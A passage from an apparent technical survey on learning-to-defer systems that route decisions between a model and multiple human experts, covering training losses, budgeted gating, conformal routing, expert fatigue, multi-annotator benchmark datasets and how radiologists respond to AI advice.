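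In the example, the divisor is 1 + 0.6 + 0.85 = 2.45. Adding a third moderator who always gives the same answers as the second raises it to 3.3.

| Option | Chance of being right | Ideal share | Ideal share with a duplicate of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice | 0.70 | 0.286 | 0.212 |
| Model's other label | 0.30 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.245 | 0.182 |
| Expert 2 | 0.85 | 0.347 | 0.258 |
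| Duplicate of expert 2 | 0.85 | – | 0.258 |

The order of the options stays the same, so a perfectly trained system still makes the right decision. But the gap between the model and expert 2 shrinks by about a quarter, although the duplicate adds no information. To get expert 2's probability of being right, a developer also has to divide the expert's share, 0.347, by the total share of the two classes, 0.408, which gives 0.85. With imperfect training, this calculation can give a "probability" above 1, such as 1.125 for an expert's share of 0.45 and a class total of 0.4.

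### What goes wrong during training

Consistency describes the result of ideal training, but real training can go wrong well before that point. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses the additive loss and four alternatives.

The additive loss has 1 + n terms for a comment that n moderators judged correctly. If the site replaces one moderator with four identical copies, a comment that only this moderator got right has a weight of 5 instead of 2. Comments that many moderators judge correctly therefore dominate training, even if the system learns little from them about when to defer.

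Liu and colleagues' PiCCE, from 2026, avoids this by rewarding only the correct expert with the highest score, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts. When two moderators are both right, training raises the higher score and lowers the other, so the same moderator is even more likely to score highest next time. A specialist whose correct answers mostly coincide with a generalist's may never recover from a low initial score.

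The other three losses have different problems. Mao, Mohri and Zhong's 2025 loss rewards the total share of all correct options, so no single comment teaches the system to prefer one correct expert to another. Cao and colleagues' asymmetric softmax has the right ideal values, but it calculates each expert's chance partly from the class scores. Errors in the expert estimates therefore disturb the classifier, and the disturbance can grow with the number of experts. Verma and colleagues also studied a one-versus-all loss, which treats every class and every expert as a separate yes-or-no question. It avoids the competition between experts, but the class probabilities need not add up to 1 during training.

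### Separate outputs for classes and experts

Montreuil and colleagues' own loss uses an ordinary softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert:

L = −ln p_y − (λ/J) Σ_j [t_j ln u_j + (1 − t_j) ln(1 − u_j)].

Here p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, u_j is the estimated chance that expert j is right, and t_j is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. J is the number of experts and λ sets their total weight. The ideal outputs are the true probabilities, so the example gives 0.7 for the model and 0.6 and 0.85 for the experts, with or without a duplicate. Every correct expert's estimate goes up, whatever the other experts answered.

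If every estimated probability is within ε of the true one, the chosen option is at most 2ε less likely to be right than the best one. The researchers use this to show that when λ is at least J, the excess error is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. The guarantee is loose, since it allows an error rate 10 percentage points above the best even when the loss is only 0.005 above its minimum.

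To test the theory, they built artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best rule. One task had 24 experts with heavily overlapping skills, and whenever deferring made sense, the strongest expert was the right choice. Another had a generalist and a specialist, and the specialist was the best choice in 15% of cases. The last had four experts, each the best in one region. The table shows how far each method's error rate exceeded that of the best rule.

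| Loss | 24 overlapping experts | Rare specialist | Four regional experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| One-versus-all | 0.294 | 0.003 | 0.082 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.304 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| PiCCE | 0.238 | 0.035 | 0.129 |
| Total share of correct options | 0.323 | 0.026 | 0.154 |
| Additive | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.151 |

PiCCE never chose the specialist on the specialist's cases, as the theory predicts, while separate outputs did so 99% of the time. The one-versus-all loss and the asymmetric softmax did almost as well on these cases, so a site with two or three moderators may gain little from the new loss. The researchers used simple linear models and designed each task to expose a particular weakness in an older loss, so the tests show that the faults can occur but not how common they are.

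Tests on photographs suggest that overlap between experts matters most. When the number of simulated experts rose from 8 to 32, the additive loss's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 71.2%, while separate outputs stayed at about 92%, compared with about 91% for the classifier alone. With five human answers per photograph from CIFAR-10H, separate outputs scored 96.2%, and four of the five older losses scored between 95.6% and 96.0%.

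Separate outputs also let developers train the classifier first and the deferral system afterwards. When the two were separate networks, training them in two stages changed accuracy by less than 0.001. A site might want two stages because, as Leitão and colleagues explain, a classifier trained jointly with the deferral system may stop learning about the comments likely to be handed over. It then can't be used to advise the moderators on those comments, or to replace them when they are away. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) studies another problem with two-stage training: a few experts may be the best choice for most cases, which leaves few training examples where anyone else should decide.

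### Combining answers

Deferral discards the model's prediction once a person takes the case. Learning to complement combines the two instead. Suppose the filter gives "toxic" a probability of 0.7, the moderator is right 85% of the time whatever the true label, and their errors are independent. If the moderator answers "toxic", Bayes' rule gives

0.7 × 0.85 / (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15) = 0.93.

If the moderator answers "not toxic", the probability of "toxic" is

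0.7 × 0.15 / (0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.29.

The combined answer is the moderator's in both cases, so it is right 85% of the time, the same as with deferral. Combining changes only the confidence, which falls to 71% when the two disagree. That could help the site decide which removals to review.

Whether the filter or the moderator is the stronger source varies from comment to comment. When the filter gives "toxic" a probability of 0.95, it outweighs the moderator, so combining the two does better than always following the moderator. An ideal deferral rule would get the same benefit without asking the moderator, since it would leave such comments to the filter. With two possible answers and one expert who is right more often than wrong, combining can never be more accurate than ideal deferral. Combining can still help when a real system wrongly predicts which source will be stronger.

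Combining a model's prediction with an expert's can improve accuracy more when there are three or more classes. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an expert is right 60% of the time and picks each wrong diagnosis 20% of the time. The best combination follows the expert, except that it chooses the first diagnosis when the expert names the third. It is right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the expert and 50% for the model.

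Adding more people can also help. If two moderators with independent errors are each right 85% of the time, and a filter that is right 70% of the time breaks ties, the team is right 90% of the time. But each decision then takes two people's time, and the gain shrinks if the moderators tend to make the same mistakes.

For numerical answers, averaging the model's estimate with even one expert's helps. If two unbiased estimates are equally accurate and have independent errors, their average has half the expected squared error of either one. Standard deferral uses the expert's number unchanged, whereas *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proposes learning to correct it.

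### A gate with a limited budget

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) combines deferring and complementing in a method called CL2DC. A network called a gate assigns a probability to every way of deciding a case. With two experts there are five: the model alone, expert 1, expert 2, the model with expert 1, and the model with expert 2. In the last two, a small second network combines the model's class probabilities and the expert's answer into new probabilities. Training minimises the loss of each option, weighted by the gate's probability of choosing it.

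The experts are usually more accurate than the model, so an unrestricted gate would nearly always involve one. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a minimum coverage ε, the share of cases that the model decides without a person. If g_i is the gate's probability of using the model alone on case i, training adds the penalty

β × max(0, ε − average of g_i)².

If the target is 0.6 and the current average is 0.45, the penalty is 0.0225β. The weight β grows during training, so the system first learns to be accurate and then to meet the target.

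Earlier methods usually set coverage after training, by ranking test cases by deferral score and moving the cut-off. A working site can't do this exactly, because it has to decide on each comment before it sees later ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that versions of their method trained for different targets gave different accuracy curves when they moved the cut-off afterwards.

Their penalty doesn't guarantee the target either, because it applies to the gate's average probability, while the finished system takes the most probable option. If, for every comment, the gate gave the model alone a probability of 0.45 and each other option less, the average would be 0.45 but the model would decide every comment alone. A site should therefore measure coverage on held-out comments.

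CL2DC also works without known correct answers. Its developers first train a classifier on majority votes, which CROWDLAB uses to produce consensus labels with quality scores. They then train CL2DC on the labels that score above 0.5.

The researchers compared CL2DC with three single-expert methods, with Verma and colleagues' method for deferring to several experts, and with LECODU, an earlier method that combines the model with randomly chosen experts. The table gives the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is the average accuracy as coverage runs from 0 to 100%.

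| Dataset | Experts | Best single-expert method | Verma and colleagues | LECODU | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 3 simulated | 77.60 | 78.84 | 81.17 | 88.88 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 2 simulated | 88.48 | 89.55 | 90.15 | 91.49 |
| Galaxies (Galaxy Zoo) | 2 simulated | 91.65 | 92.38 | 92.67 | 93.57 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 2 pathologists | 81.91 | 83.02 | 82.89 | 84.79 |
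| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 3 pathologists | 84.07 | 87.93 | 85.71 | 88.91 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 3 human experts | 88.63 | 90.14 | 88.19 | 91.53 |
| Mouse bone (MiceBone) | 8 annotators | 81.19 | 82.31 | 82.47 | 85.27 |

CL2DC did best on all seven, with every method trained under the same coverage constraint. Its lead over the best earlier method was 7.7 points on CIFAR-100, where each simulated expert was perfect on some groups of objects and poor on the rest. With human annotators, the lead was 1.0 to 2.8 points. The reference labels for the human-annotated datasets were majority votes, so they don't independently establish who was right.

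Zhang and colleagues also removed the deferring and complementing options one at a time. At high coverage, complementing was more useful than deferring on the galaxies but less useful on the mouse-bone images. They suggest that combining may bring in a weak annotator's errors when many of the available annotators are mediocre. The full method did best at most coverage levels, but it can consult only one expert per case, so it can't get the larger gains from having several people answer.

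### Experts who labelled only some cases

Most of these methods need every expert's answer to every training case. Leitão and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a working team. If all n members review every deferred case, the team can handle only 1/n as many cases as it could with one member reviewing each.

A site also has to distinguish comments a moderator didn't label from comments they labelled wrongly. Suppose a moderator is right 85% of the time but labels only a random fifth of the comments. If the loss counts every missing label as wrong, the estimated chance that the moderator is right falls to 17%. With separate outputs, a developer can leave the terms for missing labels out of the loss.

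That is enough only if the blanks are random. Moderators usually see the comments on which the filter was unsure, so their past decisions are weak evidence of how they would judge the others. Filling the blanks with predicted answers has the same weakness, because the predictions come from an unrepresentative sample. A site could get better data by sending each moderator a small random sample of comments, though they would spend some time on easy ones.

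The correct label can also be missing. Leitão and colleagues give the example of a shop that declines a suspicious purchase and so never learns whether it was fraudulent. A system that learns only from completed purchases has no direct evidence of how often its refusals were mistaken.

### Limited time

The deferral rule treats every case separately, so it would send everything to a moderator who is better than everyone else. Suppose two comments need a person, and each of two moderators can take one. The first moderator has a 0.95 chance of being right on comment 1 and 0.90 on comment 2. The second has chances of 0.90 and 0.60. The rule picks the first moderator for both comments. Giving comment 1 to the first moderator and comment 2 to the second produces 1.55 correct decisions on average, while swapping them produces 1.80. The first moderator should therefore take comment 2, which the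 second is more likely to get wrong.

Assigning cases in batches, with a limit for each person, prevents any one expert from getting too many. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reports that a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues does this and also allows different kinds of error to be weighted differently. A penalty for each consultation is a simpler way to reduce the experts' total workload. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the penalty in steps, the share of cases that the model kept rose from 77% to 94%. But using the same penalty for every expert doesn't stop one of them from getting most of the remaining cases.

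### New experts

A system with one output per expert has no output for a moderator who joins the team later. "Learning to Defer to a Population" (Tailor et al., 2024) describes a system that instead takes a small set of a person's past decisions as input. A network compresses these decisions into an embedding, and the score for deferring depends on both the case and the embedding. The system can then decide whether to defer to a new moderator without retraining.

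A deferral system still needs training data from many experts, which is expensive. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, generate most of that data. They train a network on a few labels from each expert to predict whether that expert would label a given image correctly. If so, they fill in the correct label, and otherwise they fill in a random wrong one. The deferral system then trains on these artificial labels. As the number of real labels grew, its accuracy quickly approached that of a system trained on the experts' complete answers.

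Each of the ten simulated experts in this test was always right on most classes and always wrong on the others, so one label per class would be enough to learn an expert's skills completely. The smallest experiment on photographs used two labels for each of ten classes. A developer could learn very little from two labels per class about a person who is right 80% of the time on every class.

### Changing availability and partial feedback

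A site may not know which moderators are on shift until a comment arrives, and may then learn only whether the option it chose was right. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this setting in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. The method ignores the scores of absent experts, picks the best available option and updates its scores after each decision.

The method sometimes picks an option at random to learn about those it rarely uses. It gives more weight to feedback from rarely chosen options to make up for having less of it. Its total excess cost over the best fixed linear rule provably grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases, so the bound on the average excess per case halves each time T grows eightfold. The proof assumes that one linear rule can do as well on the training loss as choosing the best rule separately for each case.

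Random choices can be harmful early on. In a test on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts, the method chose at random half the time for the first 400 articles, and about 3% of the time by the end. It learned to send articles to experts who handled them well, even as the experts' skills and availability changed. But few sites would accept random decisions on real comments. A safer approach is to choose randomly only among moderators who meet a minimum standard.

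Human feedback may also arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that have to learn from delayed feedback on only some cases, while the experts have backlogs.

### Routing without training

Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction instead of training a deferral system. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. In the simplest version, the developer takes calibration cases with known answers and records the probability the model gave each correct label. The developer uses these probabilities to set a cut-off, and the set for a new case contains every label whose probability meets it. If the calibration cases resemble the new ones, the sets contain the correct label at least as often as the developer chose, such as 95% of the time.

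If the set contains one label, the model decides. If it contains several, the system looks up how accurate each expert has been on past cases where both the correct label and the expert's answer were in the set. Suppose the model can't tell whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. One expert is right 90% of the time overall but 80% when choosing between cats and dogs, while another is right 80% of the time overall but 95% between cats and dogs. The system sends the photograph to the second expert. In the comment filter, which has only two labels, a set with several labels always contains both, so the method would always choose the moderator with the best overall record.

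The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, so the model may be right on fewer than 95% of the cases it decides. If half the sets contain a single label and all the failures occur there, the model is wrong on 10% of the cases it decides.

With one of the three image models tested, the new method was 99.2% accurate on CIFAR-10H, compared with 99.6% for the best trained method. The new method used 1,500 labels per expert instead of 50,000, and it deferred about half the photographs, while the trained method deferred all of them. On HAM10000, the new method was 89.6% accurate with 840 labels, and the trained method was 89.2% accurate with 8,000. The new method deferred more often on this dataset, on 39% of images compared with 15%. The researchers estimate that Verma and colleagues' method needs at least 11,000 to 17,000 labels per expert to reliably do better on CIFAR-10H, depending on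 whether its classifier is already trained.

The method assumes that an expert's skill depends only on the class, so it can't learn that a moderator understands one dialect better than another, as a trained deferral system could. The comparison may understate this disadvantage, because the researchers generated the experts' training labels for CIFAR-10H from confusion matrices, which record only skill by class. Still, a site with few labels or frequent staff changes could start with this method, since adding a moderator requires only a modest test set.

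### When no single answer is correct

The deferral rule depends on each expert's chance of being right, which is meaningless without a correct answer. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that deferral would be ill-posed without a consistent source of truth. For the comment "You people never learn", which 60% of readers would call toxic, the rule's choice depends on what the site treats as correct.

If the site treats the majority vote as correct, the rule favours moderators who vote with the majority. In the earlier example of eight annotators from one group and two from another, the groups disagreed about 20 comments. The two minority annotators would be marked wrong on all 20, so a system trained on the majority labels would learn never to send them those comments, which are the only ones where asking them would change the outcome.

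The site could instead count a decision as correct if it matches the opinion of a randomly chosen reader. Nobody can then be right more than 60% of the time, so a filter with the true split decides on the comment itself. The most divisive comments would therefore reach a moderator only if the moderators had information the filter lacked, such as the rest of the thread.

If each moderator's own view counts as correct, every moderator is always right. The rule then defers every comment the filter is not certain about, but gives no reason to choose one moderator over another.

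The site therefore has to decide who has the authority to rule on such comments. If the written policy does settle a comment, the site can choose whoever is most likely to apply the policy correctly.

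## Testing human–AI decision methods on multi-annotator datasets

Almost all the deferral experiments in the previous section used recorded or simulated expert answers instead of consulting a person. When a system deferred a slide to a pathologist, the researchers scored the label that the pathologist had already given it. In other experiments, they generated the expert's answer with a program.

This substitution takes little effort and lets researchers test many systems on the same cases. It gives the right result if the person would answer a handed-over case as they answered it for the dataset. That requires them to have the same information, pay the same attention, and not be swayed by the model's prediction. The mix of cases also matters, because a moderator who receives only the comments that confuse the filter is doing a different job from an annotator who labelled a random selection.

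### The datasets

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs in ten classes | 2,571 crowd workers, about 51 labels per photograph | The original CIFAR-10 label |
| Chaoyang | 6,160 patches of colon slides in four classes | 3 pathologists, who all labelled every patch | Majority vote of the three |
| MiceBone | 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres in three classes | 79, of whom 8 labelled everything | Majority vote |
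| NIH chest X-rays | 4,374 X-rays, four findings | About 3 labels per X-ray | Majority vote |
| Collab-CXR | Chest X-ray cases from 324 patients | 227 radiologists, who read cases with and without AI | Average judgment of five expert radiologists |

CIFAR-10H has the most labels, but each worker saw only 200 photographs, or 2% of the total. Two workers therefore share about four photographs on average, and three workers usually share none, so researchers can't use it to test a fixed team of three people. It also covers only CIFAR-10's test photographs, so it has no human answers for the 50,000 training photographs.

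Chaoyang's original test set contained only patches on which all three pathologists agreed, so it made no difference which pathologist a system asked. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a new split to test CL2DC. Its 1,627 test patches include some on which the pathologists disagreed, and no slide appears in both the training and test data. Zhang and colleagues describe MiceBone inconsistently, reporting one to five annotators per image but also eight people who labelled every image.

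The usual tests on CIFAR-100, HAM10000 and Galaxy Zoo use simulated experts instead of humans. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups, Zhang and colleagues made each expert perfect on six or seven groups and wrong half the time on the others. On HAM10000, one expert errs on 5% of malignant lesions and 15% of benign ones, and the other has these rates reversed. Galaxy Zoo contains answers from real volunteers, but the researchers used those as the reference labels and scored two simulated experts against them. These two experts are described as having the same error rates on the same kinds of galaxy, which is presumably a mistake, since a system would gain nothing from choosing between them.

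Invented experts make it easy to check whether a method can find a specialist, but the size of the gain depends on the skills researchers give them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose sharply when Zhang and colleagues went from two experts to three, then levelled off because the first three experts already covered all 20 groups of classes between them. Ramgolam and colleagues made each expert perfect on eight of ten classes because weaker experts would rarely be worth asking and near-perfect ones would make the classifier redundant. They also deliberately used a small, fallible classifier, as others in the field do. Such tests can show that a method works when deferral is useful, but they can't show how often that is the case.

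### Turning labels into an expert

Even with real labels, researchers have to decide what counts as one expert.

| Construction | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only people who labelled everything | Each person's skills, and the mistakes they share | All the other annotators, and the gaps in a real team's availability |
| Draw a random annotator's label for each item | The range of answers to each item | Personal skill, because the expert's identity changes from item to item |
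| Pool workers into a group, sometimes with added noise | The group's average skill | Specialists within the group, and realistic accuracy if there is noise |
| Simulate answers from a confusion matrix | One person's error rates for each class | Which items are hard, and so most correlated errors |

The eight MiceBone annotators who labelled all 7,240 images each match the majority vote on 84 to 86% of them. People willing to label that many images may be more alike than the other 71 annotators. A system has little to gain from distinguishing between these eight unless they do well on different kinds of images.

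Zhang and colleagues put the single-expert methods at a disadvantage by giving them one randomly chosen label per image. On Chaoyang, where the three pathologists score 91%, 88% and 99%, labels chosen this way are right about 93% of the time. A hospital that could consult only one pathologist would choose the most accurate, so a fairer comparison would give the single-expert methods the most accurate pathologist's labels.

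Pooling annotators can hide specialists. Suppose half the photographs show animals and half show vehicles, and a model is right 88% of the time on both. One worker is right on 98% of animals and 70% of vehicles, and another is the reverse. A system that sends each photograph to the right specialist is right 98% of the time. If the researchers instead treat the two workers as one expert and answer each request with a random worker's label, that expert is right 84% of the time on both kinds of photograph. The system then does best by never deferring, and its accuracy stays at 88%. If the researchers also replace a tenth of the answers with wrong ones, the expert's accuracy falls to about 76%.

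Pooling annotators' answers can also simulate an expert who is more accurate than any single annotator. If three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 84% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 93% of the time. A test that counts this vote as one consultation understates the cost, because it leaves out two of the three workers.

Simulating experts from confusion matrices makes their errors too independent. When three simulated experts are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. It would be right only 90% of the time if the same blurred photographs misled all three. Real annotators fall somewhere in between, so these simulations exaggerate the benefit of asking several people.

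### Experts who change during a session

These constructions usually treat a person's skill as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies what happens when it changes. The paper cites an experiment in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

CIFAR-10H records the order in which each worker answered, so the researchers could compare each worker's first 100 answers with their last 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 of the 2,571 workers. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so a filter based on those checks would have kept them. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so the photographs did not cause the drop.

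Drops this large affected only 0.7% of workers, and a few of them could be due to chance. If every worker were steadily right 95% of the time, we would expect about one such drop among 2,571 people. A worker who is steadily right 85% of the time has about a 2% chance of such a drop. Counting the workers who improved by more than ten points would give a better idea of how many of the 18 really got worse.

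Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 workers as experts. Workers 1004 and 54 had passed the attention checks, and Worker 454 had failed them. Worker 454's accuracy was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then fell sharply. Worker 1004's accuracy dropped to about 15% around photographs 100 to 120 and then recovered. Worker 54's accuracy improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

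The best deferral rule stays the same, except that the expert's chance of being right depends on the time t. Tracking time helps only if, on the same kind of case, the expert is better than the model at some times and worse at others. If the expert is always better, the system should defer regardless of the time.

The researchers built two versions. One has a separate deferral output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. At each step, the network receives the image and an indicator of whether the expert's last known answer was right. During training, this indicator always refers to the previous case. In use, the expert's result is available only for deferred cases, so after any other case the network reuses the last available result.

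Because nobody labelled the training photographs, the researchers simulated the experts' answers to them. They smoothed each worker's 200 results into an accuracy curve with 50 steps. At step t, the simulated expert answered correctly with the probability the curve gave for that step, regardless of the photograph. They then tested the systems on new photographs, first with answers simulated in the same way and then with the workers' real answers in their original order.

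| System accuracy | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers, ordinary deferral | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Simulated answers, one output per step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Simulated answers, recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Simulated answers, recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Real answers, ordinary deferral | 87.7% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
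| Real answers, one output per step | 92.2% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| Real answers, recurrent network | 91.5% | 90.8% | 96.1% |

On the real answers, the recurrent network's gain over ordinary deferral was statistically significant for workers 454 and 1004 but not for worker 54.

The accuracy curve used in training came from the same 200 answers that the researchers replayed in the test, so these results don't show that the system can predict a person's next session. Worker 1004's lapse came at exactly the point where the system had been trained to predict it, and there is no reason to think it would come at the same point another day. To test whether the system can predict a new session, each worker would have to complete at least two. The replay does check that the method still works when some photographs are harder than others, which the simulation ignores.

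Feedback about the expert's recent answers contributed little here, though it would matter more in a new session. Removing it lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from knowing the curve in advance. The researchers also lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps at unexpected times. During these dips, the recurrent network's lead over ordinary deferral fell from 3.3 to 2.4 points for worker 454, from 2.2 to 0.7 for worker 1004 and from 0.9 to 0.2 for worker 54. Feedback accounted for 0.2 to 0.6 points of the remaining lead. When sessions ran ten steps longer than in training and worker 54 did worse than expected, the network was 1.6 points less accurate than ordinary deferral.

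A second experiment used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over a working week. Mou and colleagues based the pattern of fatigue on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each preliminary report matched the final version. They doubled the changes over time and rescaled them to the range of accuracies that real radiologists had achieved on the X-ray dataset. The drift was still too small to affect the deferral decisions, so they amplified it again, until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. With this larger drift and one model per weekday, the area under the ROC curve was 0.836 for the recurrent network and 0.792 for ordinary deferral. They call this a stress test rather than an estimate of how real radiologists perform. The experiment also suggests that ordinary fatigue may often be too mild to justify a more complicated system.

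In a third experiment, on tweets, the researchers invented three accuracy curves that each crossed the classifier's accuracy of about 88%. The recurrent network beat ordinary deferral by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

A system that stops deferring to a tired expert also stops learning whether the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check, much as Dang and colleagues' online method sometimes chooses at random. They also warn that an employer could use the records of a person's accuracy to monitor staff, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions.

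### Accuracy at each workload

An accuracy–coverage curve shows how much of the experts' time a system used, which average accuracy doesn't. It plots the accuracy of the final decisions against coverage, which runs from 0%, where a person takes part in every decision, to 100%, where the model decides everything.

The area under the curve averages accuracy over all levels of coverage, so it can hide differences at a particular workload. Suppose system A is 95% accurate at 0% coverage, 93% at 50% and 80% at 100%, with straight lines in between. Its area is

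0.5 × (95 + 93)/2 + 0.5 × (93 + 80)/2 = 90.25.

System B scores 91%, 91% and 89% at the same points, so its area is 90.5. B has the larger area, but a site whose moderators can review half the comments should choose A, which is two percentage points more accurate at that workload.

An area also needs a baseline. Suppose a site sends randomly chosen cases to its best expert. As coverage rises, accuracy falls in a straight line from the expert's accuracy to the model's, so the area is the average of the two. We can compare this baseline with the results Zhang and colleagues published for CL2DC and for Verma and colleagues' method of deferring to several experts.

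| Dataset | Model alone | Best annotator | Area, random assignment to best annotator | Area, Verma and colleagues | Area, CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, 3 pathologists | 72.7% | 99% | 85.8 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Chaoyang, 2 pathologists | 72.7% | 91% | 81.8 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| NIH chest X-rays | 85.4% | 94% | 89.7 | 90.1 | 91.5 |
| MiceBone | 78.1% | 86% | 82.1 | 82.3 | 85.3 |

CL2DC beats random assignment by about 2 to 3 points, and Verma and colleagues' method beats it by about 0.2 to 2. The best single-expert method scored 84.1 on Chaoyang with three pathologists, which is worse than sending randomly chosen cases to the best pathologist, partly because the method learned from randomly drawn labels. These comparisons are approximate because the annotators' accuracies are rounded and training the model together with the gate may have changed the model's own accuracy.

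Many researchers train one system and then produce the whole curve by moving the cut-off for deferral. This can mislead because a system trained for one workload may perform poorly at another. Suppose half of a site's comments are about football and half are about politics. A filter trained to decide half the comments specializes in football, and gets 98% right on football but only 60% on politics. A filter trained to decide everything gets 90% right on football and 84% on politics. If the site moves the first filter's cut-off until it decides everything, it gets 79% right overall, although the same method can reach 87% when trained for that workload. If the second filter decides only the football comments, it gets 90% right, compared with 98% for the first filter.

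When versions of a method give different curves, as CL2DC's did, a researcher could publish whichever looked better. For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues instead trained every method separately with minimum coverage set to 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. This requires five training runs per method, but each point on a curve then comes from a system trained for roughly that workload.

Researchers who move a cut-off should choose the new value on separate validation cases and report the resulting coverage on the test set, even if it misses the target.

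### When the experts write the answer key

On Chaoyang, MiceBone and the NIH X-rays, the reference label is a majority vote of annotators, and the same annotators serve as the experts. Each expert's own vote therefore helps determine the label used to judge that expert.

Scoring annotators against a majority vote that includes their own answers can greatly inflate their scores when there are few annotators. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins. Each disagrees with the majority only when the other two both give the opposite answer, which has a probability of 0.25, so each would appear to be 75% accurate. If each person is really right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, each appears to be right 84% of the time.

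We can estimate the effect on the NIH X-rays, where three annotators judge whether an X-ray shows airspace opacity (an unusually white area of lung) and match the majority about 89%, 94% and 80% of the time. If each X-ray has exactly three labels, at most one annotator can be outvoted on it, so the annotators disagreed on about 11 + 6 + 20 = 37% of X-rays and were unanimous on 63%. We can then compare each annotator with the other two, using only the X-rays on which those two agree. For the third annotator, the other two agree on 63 + 20 = 83% of X-rays, and the third matches them on 63/83, or 76%, of those. The same calculation gives 85% for the first annotator and 91% for the second. All three scores fall, even though this check leaves out the X-rays on which the other two disagree.

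The pathologist with 99% accuracy in Chaoyang poses a different problem. The other two were outvoted on 9% and 12% of patches, so if the three never gave three different answers, those two disagreed with each other on about 21%. On all of these patches, the best pathologist's vote decided the reference label, so that vote was correct by definition. Where the other two agreed, the best pathologist matched them about 99% of the time, which is good evidence of skill on the easier patches. But the dataset contains no evidence about who was right on the contested patches, where the choice of pathologist matters most.

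Circular labels also inflate the measured benefit of consulting an expert over relying on the model, because the experts' votes help define the correct answer and the model's prediction doesn't. The labels used to train CL2DC come partly from the same annotators too.

CIFAR-10H avoids this because its reference labels came from the original dataset, not from the 2,571 workers, though some of those labels are wrong. In Collab-CXR, a separate panel of five radiologists supplies the reference. The panel's reference is still an opinion, and the panel may make the same mistakes as other radiologists, but participants can't improve their scores by voting for their own answers.

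### How people respond to advice

Recorded labels show what people decided on their own, so they are reasonable evidence for a system that asks for a person's answer without showing them the model's prediction. A person who sees the prediction may copy its mistakes, or ignore it when it is right.

Suppose a model and a radiologist are each wrong on 10% of X-rays, independently. If the radiologist labels the X-rays without seeing the model's predictions, both are wrong on only 1%. But if the radiologist sees the predictions and accepts half of the model's mistakes without question, both are wrong on about 5.5%, and this increase can't be measured from a dataset of unaided labels.

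Collab-CXR comes from an experiment that directly measured how radiologists respond to AI advice. They gave probabilities for a range of findings on past X-rays, with AI predictions available for only some readings. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed all 227 participants across three versions of the experiment. In one, 159 radiologists read different cases with and without AI. In another, 33 read the same cases both ways in separate sessions. The remaining 35 read each case without AI and then again with it, so their results combine the effect of AI with that of a second look.

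Accuracy on the 15 findings that had AI predictions averaged 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. This average gain is small, but the effect of AI differed greatly between radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the participants and measured how far each radiologist's probabilities were from the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI reduced this error by 1.4 points for the radiologist it helped most and increased it by 1.3 points for the one it harmed most. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists' answers worse overall and on half the individual findings.

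Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they measured both on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points more benefit. Using the same cases can be misleading because a radiologist who has bad luck on a few cases without AI looks weak, and will probably read those cases better the next time with or without help.

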